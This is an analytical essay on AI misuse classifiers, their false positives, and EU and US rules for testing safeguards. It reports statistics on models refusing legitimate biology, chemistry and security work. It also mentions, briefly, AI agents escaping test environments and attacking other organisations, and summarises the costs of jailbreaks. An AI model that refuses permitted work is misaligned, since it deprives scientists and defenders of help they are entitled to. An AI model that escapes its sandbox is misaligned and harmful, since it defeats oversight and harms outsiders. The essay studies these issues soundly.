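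The probe, which uses the least computing of any part of the system, may also be the hardest on scientists. Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. In the final system, a probe flag only sends the exchange for a closer look, but the probe's score still counts for slightly more than half of the final decision.

### 499 false alarms in 500

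A classifier that flags 0.05% of exchanges produces 500 flags per million. If only one of the million exchanges is harmful and the classifier flags it, the other 499 flags are false. Only 0.2% of its flags are then correct, even though it leaves 99.95% of the harmless exchanges unflagged. If 100 exchanges were harmful and it flagged them all, 400 flags would still be false.

The 499 wrong refusals in a million exchanges fall mostly on people whose ordinary work resembles the hazard. If they were spread evenly, they would hardly bother anyone. But suppose that virologists and toxicologists account for 1,000 of the million exchanges and 400 of the wrong refusals. They would have 40% of their requests wrongly refused, compared with about 0.01% for everyone else, and the average would still be 0.05%. A cyber filter concentrates wrong refusals on security staff in the same way.

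A model's average score can hide the effect of refusals on science questions, as tests of Fable 5 show. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, reports two sets of scores from the testing company Vals AI. In one, a weaker model answered whatever Fable 5 refused, and in the other each refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely changed the overall score, which fell from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

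### Refusals in biology, chemistry and security

*FORTRESS* measures both sides of the trade-off by pairing each of 500 harmful prompts with a harmless one on a similar subject. One pair asks for laboratory protocols for a nerve agent and for aspirin. The risk score is the average share of a harm checklist that a model's answers to the harmful prompts satisfy. The over-refusal score is the share of harmless prompts it refuses. Four of the 26 models show the range:

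| Model | Risk score (out of 100) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8% |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.6% |

Models that refused more of the harmless prompts usually gave less help with the harmful ones, but the size of this tradeoff varied a great deal. OpenAI's o1 refused about a quarter as many harmless prompts as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its risk score was less than eight points higher. Some models, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, did fairly badly on both measures.

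These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the harmless prompts are easy to recognize as harmless. A chemist who studies antidotes to nerve agents would ask questions much closer to the harmful prompts they are paired with, so the scores probably understate how often specialists are refused. The benchmark also leaves out offensive hacking, partly because its creators could not separate legitimate from harmful uses well enough to grade the answers automatically.

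*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts closer to professional work. It has 47 sets of three biology research prompts, and each set presents the same task at three levels of risk (benign, borderline and dual-use). Across 19 leading models, outright refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. A scientist's chance of getting an answer therefore depended mostly on which company's model they used.

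A high refusal rate did not mean that a model was good at recognising risk. The researchers measured that with Youden's J:

J = share of risky prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use prompts, which suggests that the extra refusals blocked safer work.

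J usefully corrects the plain refusal rate, but it has limits as a safety measure. It uses direct questions, so it doesn't test whether a model resists jailbreaks. FAR.AI later jailbroke Grok 4.5, a newer model from the same company, for an average of $58. J also counts refusing a dual-use prompt as a success, which a virologist with an approved project would dispute. Half of the models that could be checked gave hedged, partial help with dual-use prompts, which a simple count of refusals misses.

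Models also refuse legitimate requests from security staff. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 real requests from a college cyber defence competition. Models refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of requests for help analysing malware. They refused requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. A person can rephrase a refused request, but the researchers warn that an automated defence system may be unable to.

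One paper concludes that models respond to how a request sounds and should reason about intent and authorisation instead. That would help when a defender's purpose is plain from the conversation, but less when an attacker can claim the same purpose. Anthropic decided to block exploit development in Fable 5 for everyone for this reason.

### Fable 5 and the giraffe question

According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, the company launched the model with "fallback to Opus 4.8 on every topic related to biology and cybersecurity". Many of the blocks that followed were therefore correct applications of a very broad rule. For the person blocked, this hardly differs from a classifier error, but it requires a different remedy, because a more accurate classifier would only have enforced the rule more consistently.

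*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous paper, tested the first version of the model on 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The model's safeguards blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. They also blocked 11 on virology, nine on college chemistry and eight on college medicine, but none on computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

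The test leaves little doubt that the filter blocked ordinary coursework. The tester stresses that it blocked school biology more often than virology, but with so few questions, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence of a real difference.

Other measurements from June 2026 differ mainly because they count different things:

| Who measured | What they counted | Share blocked or rerouted |
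|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions of all users | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its general index | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks | About 35% |
| Anonymous tester | Exam questions, half of them on biology, chemistry or medicine | 36% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cyber security questions | Nearly 100% |

As Tech Jacks Solutions notes, nobody has independently verified Anthropic's figure, and it means little to users whose queries are the kind that trigger the filter. The figure is also a share of sessions, so it is not comparable with the earlier classifiers' 0.05% of individual exchanges. If sessions averaged ten exchanges and each had at most one block, 5% of sessions would be 0.5% of exchanges, ten times the earlier rate.

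One of the people included in those averages was Mike Famulare, who models infectious diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* quotes him as saying that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of nearly every session on his account, even when he typed only "Hello". Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* offers a possible explanation. The classifiers also check files, memory and search results that the model reads, so a disease researcher's project could trigger them before he asks anything.

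The fix made after the June withdrawal extended the problem to programmers. The personal blog rentierdigital reports that in a test by BridgeMind, a benchmark project, nine of 12 debugging tasks went to Opus 4.8. The account is second-hand, and with only 12 tasks, the true share could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. Still, the result suggests that closing one narrow jailbreak caused considerable problems for some programmers.

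### What a weaker model's answer is worth

Rerouting reduces C, the loss from a wrong refusal, because the user still gets an answer, but the size of the reduction depends on the task. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so rerouting may not explain the whole gap. A school biology question probably loses nothing by being rerouted, but a researcher who chose Fable 5 because the older model had failed is sent back to the older model.

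When the filter blocks a request in a chat, the conversation moves to a weaker model and stays there until the user switches back, and the same text may then trigger the filter again. Businesses that use Fable 5 through its API get only a refusal unless they have set up rerouting themselves.

Users may also pay for a blocked request. Since at least September 2026, Anthropic has charged for requests that its biology filter blocks before any answer appears, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It does not charge when its cyber filter blocks a request at the same stage. Anthropic says its false positive rates are lowest in the categories it charges for. But a virologist whose legitimate question is blocked still pays for the refusal and then for the weaker model's answer.

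Rerouting is also less useful if users don't know about it. Fable 5 launched with hidden limits on help with developing frontier AI models. Anthropic then told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible, and apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff". A researcher who does not know that a filter affected a response cannot object to the filtering, and may mistake the response for the best the model can do.

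### Narrower rules

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from outside experts, and retrained it. Anthropic reports that this reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85%. Students, doctors and patients asking about laboratory results gained most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the company still described the model as unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

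Anthropic says that waiting for a precise classifier, instead of starting with a broad one and narrowing it later, would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, for programmers and lawyers as well as biologists. Refusing some requests from biologists so that everyone else could have the model earlier seems defensible for a few weeks and harder to defend the longer it lasts.

In September, Anthropic began allowing users to search for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cyber security, partly because of this change. Searching for vulnerabilities was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. Some of the improvement therefore comes from a change in what counts as a false positive, so the 60% figure does not show how much better the classifier became at telling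 attackers from defenders.

A narrower rule can also let more harmful requests through. Anthropic says it verified that the new biology classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use requests. An authority should ask for the detection rates before and after the change, measured on the same prompts, because a developer could cut false positives by 85% just by raising the classifier's threshold.

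### Exemptions for checked institutions

Vetting changes p, the chance that a request is harmful. Under the earlier ratio, a harmful answer does 10,000 times as much damage as a wrong refusal. If one in 1,000 requests of some kind from the public is harmful, the developer should block them all. If checking a laboratory lowers the chance to one in 100,000, the developer should answer the laboratory's requests. Changing the threshold for everyone cannot serve both groups as well as vetting does.

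Exempting laboratories from the safeguards makes misuse rarer but possibly worse, because a trained virologist who meant harm could do much more with an answer than a novice could. That is a reason to exempt laboratories only for the subjects they work on, and to log their questions.

Anthropic has several such schemes. Its Cyber Verification Program loosens the cyber safeguards on Opus models for defenders, and its Life Sciences Verification Program loosens biology safeguards for life scientists. They have been slow to reach the people the safeguards hinder most. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced in August that researchers could apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project, but those in biology and chemistry would be limited to Opus-class models for the time being. The company was only starting to enrol participants in a programme for access to its Mythos models,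 which it had developed with the US government. In September it still expected to open enrolment to scientists "soon". Most professional biologists therefore went without the best model for at least three months after its release.

### Appeals

Someone without an exemption can report a wrong block through a feedback button, and Anthropic says such reports help it narrow the safeguards. Reporting may help later users, but it is not an appeal, because the company does not promise on its help page to decide the individual case or to respond by a deadline.

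Appeals would work better for accounts than for individual requests. A full appeal for every blocked request would be impractical at 500 flags per million exchanges, and attackers could submit borderline requests to learn the filter's limits from the rulings. A researcher who is blocked repeatedly could instead ask a person to review the project once. A successful appeal would exempt that line of work and refund the blocked requests. Reviewers would need some knowledge of the field and a deadline of days, since a hospital under cyber attack cannot wait weeks.

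### Refusal figures as part of an approval

An authority could require developers to publish how often they block legitimate users. A single average would be nearly useless, so developers should report separate rates for fields such as virology, toxicology, chemistry and defensive security, using requests written by working professionals. They should count rerouted and hedged answers as well as refusals, and use the same settings as in the tests of resistance to jailbreaks.

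Such tests would take little work. If a filter blocks none of 300 typical requests from virologists, the authority can be 95% confident that the filter blocks fewer than about 1% of requests like them. The authority would have to keep some of the requests secret, since a developer could otherwise train the filter to let them through. It would also have to repeat the test whenever the filter changed.

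A cap on refusals would protect scientists, but a developer close to the limit might meet it by loosening the filter on the most dangerous subjects, where false positives are most common. A safer rule would require developers with a high refusal rate in any field to offer professionals in that field a working route to an exemption. Under that rule, Anthropic could have kept its broad block on biology in June if its access programme had been ready at launch.

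## What the law requires of misuse safeguards

An authority that wanted to cap refusals, set the length of an expert test or suspend a model over a jailbreak would find little in current law to rely on. Laws on frontier AI can place four different duties on a developer:

- to have safeguards against misuse;
- to test whether they work;
- to disclose the safeguards and the test results, to officials or to the public;
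- to withhold the model if the safeguards are inadequate.

A developer can meet some of these duties and fail others. For example, a developer that openly describes weak safeguards has met its duty to disclose them. Only the last duty makes working safeguards a condition of release. EU law comes closest to covering all four duties. US state laws mainly require disclosure, and the federal government relies on voluntary cooperation.

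### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, could spread widely, and could significantly affect the EU market, for instance by harming public health or security. It presumes a model falls into this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the developer can argue otherwise.

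The main provision is artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Developers of these models have to:

- evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber attacks.

The article therefore requires developers to test their models and to have safeguards wherever a risk needs mitigating. It does not state how well the safeguards must work, and developers do not need official approval before releasing a model. The Commission's main power is to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model after its release.

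Publishing a model's weights under an open licence does not remove these duties. The Act exempts some open-source models from documentation rules, but not those with systemic risk (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A company can therefore have different duties for two models it sells at the same time.

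### When the Code of Practice allows a release

Most of the detail is in a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company that signs it should decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

The company starts by dividing each risk into tiers. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, it must define the tiers by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. For biology, a company might define three:

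1. The model repeats what textbooks contain.
2. It significantly helps a novice make a known weapon.
3. It helps an expert design a new one.

A company whose model reaches the second tier must apply the safeguards it has described for that tier and justify why the remaining risk is acceptable.

The developer must also leave a safety margin in case its judgement about risk is wrong, which is separate from the safety margin in Anthropic's classifiers. This margin has to allow for tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, capabilities that improve after the test, and safeguards that somebody circumvents or switches off.

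The company may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary, then add protection and repeat the assessment. It must also act if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. This is the clearest duty to withhold release in any of the texts, and the duty continues after launch.

Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the examples given of such pressure are jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. Their strength must also suit how the company distributes the model. Developers of open-weight models will find this hard to meet because people with the weights can often train refusals away. These developers would probably have to show that the model itself lacks the dangerous capability.

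The scheme's weakness is that the company chooses its own tiers, decides how much risk is acceptable, and can estimate the risk with a single word such as "moderate". A company that tolerates a lot of risk can therefore meet the release rule more easily than a cautious one, unless officials challenge its reasoning.

### Who tests the safeguards

The more a company's safety argument depends on its safeguards, the more thoroughly the Code requires it to test them. Filters matter little for a model with no dangerous biological ability, but if they are the only reason to think the release is safe, the company must test them in breadth and depth, including against jailbreaks. It must consider whether they work as planned, whether anyone has already got round them, and how likely they are to become less effective.

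Testers must be at least as good at getting dangerous work out of the model as the attackers in the company's own risk scenarios. This lets the company choose which attackers its testers must match. If its scenarios cover only novices, its testers can meet the standard without imitating the skilled attackers who may account for most of the remaining harm.

The Code also sets conditions for the testers' work:

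- The team needs technical skill and knowledge of the hazard. A relevant doctorate or three years of directly relevant work are among the indications of this.
- It should get the version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate, so that it can see what the filters are holding back.
- It needs enough time, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

Ten people working eight hours a day could put in 1,600 hours over 20 business days, close to the total for the bounty on Anthropic's final classifier system. But the 20 days also have to cover designing the test and analysing the results, and the Code does not set the size of the team.

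Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than another model that has already been through the process. A company is also exempt if it has searched for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It can still release the model, but must treat the missing test as an extra source of uncertainty.

After release, the company has to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable public version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it cannot normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. These protections would remove some of the legal risk that discourages researchers from reporting jailbreaks, but they apply to evaluators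 the company has selected and may not help someone who finds a jailbreak using an ordinary account. It is also unclear whether they cover participants in Anthropic's bounty programme, who sign a much stricter agreement.

### What the AI Office receives

The Code's main duty of disclosure is the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In it, the company must give:

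- its detailed reasons for considering the risk acceptable;
- the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- the risk with safeguards in place, compared with what the model can do when testers draw out its full abilities;
- a description of the safeguards and their limitations;
- its test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
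- any available reports by outside evaluators.

The conditions under which a company's reasons would no longer hold come close to the conditional approval an authority might want. For example, a company could write that its reasons no longer hold if a universal jailbreak stays publicly usable for more than a week. If that happened, it would have to update the report and reassess the risk. But the company writes the condition, no official has to agree to it, and the deadline for the update is only "a reasonable amount of time".

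The company must give the AI Office its report by the time the model reaches the market. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 more business days for the full one. Officials might therefore still be waiting for the test results three weeks after the public gets access.

Companies have to publish summaries of their reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercial secrets and details that would help an attacker.

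The company must also report serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber security breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or property. Each period begins when the company learns that its model was involved. A jailbreak that harms nobody does not trigger any of these deadlines, although it may count as a near miss that requires an update to the Model Report.

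### Signatories and other developers

The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48. In July 2025, Meta said it would not sign, and xAI said it would sign only the safety and security chapter.

Companies that don't sign the Code must still obey *Article 55*. Unless they comply with a European harmonised standard (a technical standard drawn up at the Commission's request), they "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". A company could, for instance, submit its own safety case with test results from a different method. It would then have to persuade the Commission that the method was adequate, while a signatory can point to measures the Commission already knows.

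Signing does not prove compliance, though. Samwald and colleagues note that adherence is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its legal duties.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. The law firm Sorainen reports that the Commission adopted detailed procedures for evaluating models in July, including access through their programming interfaces.

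The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later in August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In the first, the Office asked developers of leading models about security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Only the first set bears directly on misuse safeguards.

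Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that all the companies had replied by early November. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the Commission had received incident reports but had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that enforcement always starts with requests for information and that formal investigations were also possible.

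These incidents involved models that went beyond their instructions during tests, so we can infer little from them about how the Commission would treat a jailbreak of a public model. They have instead raised the question of whether the Act applies to models still in testing. Some lawyers argue that it does not. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, according to a Commission official, the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but the Act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

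Virkkunen has also said that, in her opinion, a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The Code, however, allows a company to release a model with dangerous capabilities, such as OpenAI's Astra, if the company finds the risk acceptable with safeguards in place.

How far the Commission can check such judgements is uncertain. In November, several civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, sent EU leaders an open letter on enforcement. They complained that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to verify test results, and to escalate from questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. According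 to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, one of the groups, Pour Demain, had earlier found the AI Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise these models by 2030.

A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, which has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The channel could matter for safeguards because an employee would be much more likely than an outside tester to notice a gap like the one in Anthropic's filtering of contractor chats.

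### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards, use outside evaluators and decide whether to deploy a model. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played in them.

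The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, with the model contributing in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Information does not count if it is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model, so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same one. This rule avoids the moving baseline in the cyber severity scales.

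SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but it does not forbid them from releasing a poorly protected model. A company breaks the law if it promises to withhold a model until its safeguards pass a test and then releases it before they do. A company can reduce what it must do by promising less. It can also change its framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change, so a rewrite like Anthropic's in February 2026 would be lawful if the company disclosed it properly.

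Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A successful jailbreak does not by itself count as a critical safety incident. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. For the company with a turnover of 20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be hundreds of times larger.

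New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law as amended. It covers developers of a similar size and also requires them to publish a safety framework. They have 72 hours to report an incident and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amendments removed that ban, which was the only direct duty to withhold release in either state's law.

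Illinois's SB 315 also requires companies to undergo audits from 2028. An audit can reveal that a company is not keeping its published commitments, such as running its filters on all traffic. It is less useful for judging whether the filters are strong enough, unless the auditor can measure them against a standard other than the company's own commitments.

California's two further laws of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, began as proposals about who does such checking. As first introduced, SB 813 would have let private bodies certify developers' handling of risk, and AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors. Neither proposal set a limit on jailbreaks. Registered auditors and certifiers could make test results more trustworthy, but a developer that chose and paid its own certifier would have reason to look for a lenient one.

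Congress could override some of these requirements. A bipartisan draft bill from around the start of June 2026 would create a federal framework and temporarily displace certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary arrangement for models with advanced cyber capabilities. He had withdrawn an earlier version amid concerns that it could make American AI companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The final order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance before release, as Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* explains.

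An executive order gave the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyber attacks. The head of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models" (Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*).

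The other part is a framework under which developers can offer the government early access to those models. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for designing it. Access would last up to 30 days. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* places this period before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so the government could see it before even a limited preview.

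The classified benchmark measures whether a model could find and exploit unknown flaws, but not how long the model's filters would keep a criminal from using that ability. Because the benchmark is secret, developers cannot train their models to do well or badly on particular questions, but outsiders also cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible. The benchmark does not cover biological weapons, for which developers built their strictest safeguards.

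Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, read the order as a sign that models with advanced cyber capabilities may need closer coordination between companies and the government. That proved right within weeks, when the government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic had promised officials early access to its models before the framework was due.

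A company could refuse such a request without breaking the order. But it would know that the government could use other legal powers to take its product off the market, without any published standard for what it had done wrong. Developers may find that harder to plan for than a licence with written conditions.

### What the texts leave open

None of the texts in this table limits how often, or how easily, attackers may break a model's safeguards:

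| Text | Jailbreak rate | Attacker the misuse safeguards must stop | Test protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | None | None | Requires standardised protocols but does not supply one |
| EU Code of Practice | None | Left to the developer's risk scenarios | Conditions for staff, access and time, but no set attacks or pass mark |
| California, SB 53 | None | None | Left to the developer |
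| New York, RAISE Act as amended | None | None | Left to the developer |
| US executive order of June 2026 | None | None | Classified benchmark of cyber capability, with no test of safeguards |

The Code does describe attackers in detail where it covers theft of the model. Companies have to protect the model's weights against several kinds of intruder, including a group equivalent to about ten experienced cyber security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

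Applying the same description to jailbreaks shows a large gap. Ten people working 40 hours a week for 12 weeks would put in 4,800 hours, while AISI's experts needed about seven hours to jailbreak one of the better-defended systems. A company can therefore be required to protect its weights from a team with thousands of hours to spend, yet release the same model behind filters that an expert can beat in a day. Theft is worse in one respect, because the thief keeps the model permanently and can use it without monitoring. But an attacker who needs only a few dozen answers may do just as well with a jailbreak.

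### Whether the law should contain a number

The best argument for a numerical standard is that officials could enforce it. Suppose experts broke a model's safeguards in six hours and the Commission wanted to fine the developer because the safeguards were not "sufficiently robust". The developer could answer that its monitoring and account bans kept the overall risk acceptable. To win, the Commission would have to dispute the developer's estimates of how many attackers there are and how much the model helps them, and nobody can measure either well. If the law required safeguards to withstand 100 hours of expert attack, the test result would be enough to prove a violation.

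A numerical standard would also make it harder for companies to relax their safeguards when competition increases. Under the Code and SB 53, developers largely set the important limits themselves. Lawmakers already accept precise figures on related subjects, including the amount of computing that brings a model under the law, the number of days allowed for reporting an incident, and the budget of a hypothetical thief.

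However, a jailbreak figure means little unless readers know how the test was run. If a law had required that a universal jailbreak cost at least $10,000 to find, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed on FAR.AI's method, even though AISI found jailbreaks within hours. Developers would prefer whichever test was easier to pass, so a law that set a number would also have to specify the attackers' skill and tools, the questions and the grading.

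Choosing a useful minimum is also hard. Judging by AISI's results, a 100-hour minimum would probably have kept every system it has reported on off the market, while a five-hour minimum would have allowed some that an expert can defeat in an afternoon. Lawmakers might reasonably prefer the stricter figure for biological weapons, but that would come close to banning the general release of capable models, at least until safeguards improve.

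Any numerical standard for safeguards set in law would soon be out of date. Safeguards can improve greatly within months, as AISI's tests showed, and a new public attack could suddenly reverse the gain. Enforcement of the AI Act for frontier models began two years after the Act entered into force. A number written into it in 2024 would have been based on safeguards that predated Anthropic's first classifiers.

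A fixed limit might even protect careless companies. A developer that had passed the official test could argue that it owed nothing more, even if it knew of a jailbreak that the test had missed. It could also pass by refusing more legitimate requests, so lawmakers would have to add a second limit, for refusals. The Code's recitals do encourage methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical capabilities.

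These objections apply mainly to putting the number in a statute. A legislature could instead require an expert test of a stated minimum length, specify which attackers the testers must imitate, and give a public body the power to set and revise the pass mark for each hazard. In the EU, a harmonised standard under Article 55 could do this without amending the Act. Developers that met the standard would be legally presumed to comply, and others would have to prove that their own method protects the public equally well.

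Missing the pass mark could shift the burden of proof to the developer instead of triggering an automatic ban. The developer would have to restrict the model to vetted users unless it could show that monitoring or other measures made up for the weakness. Officials could then act without first proving that the company's private judgement was unreasonable.
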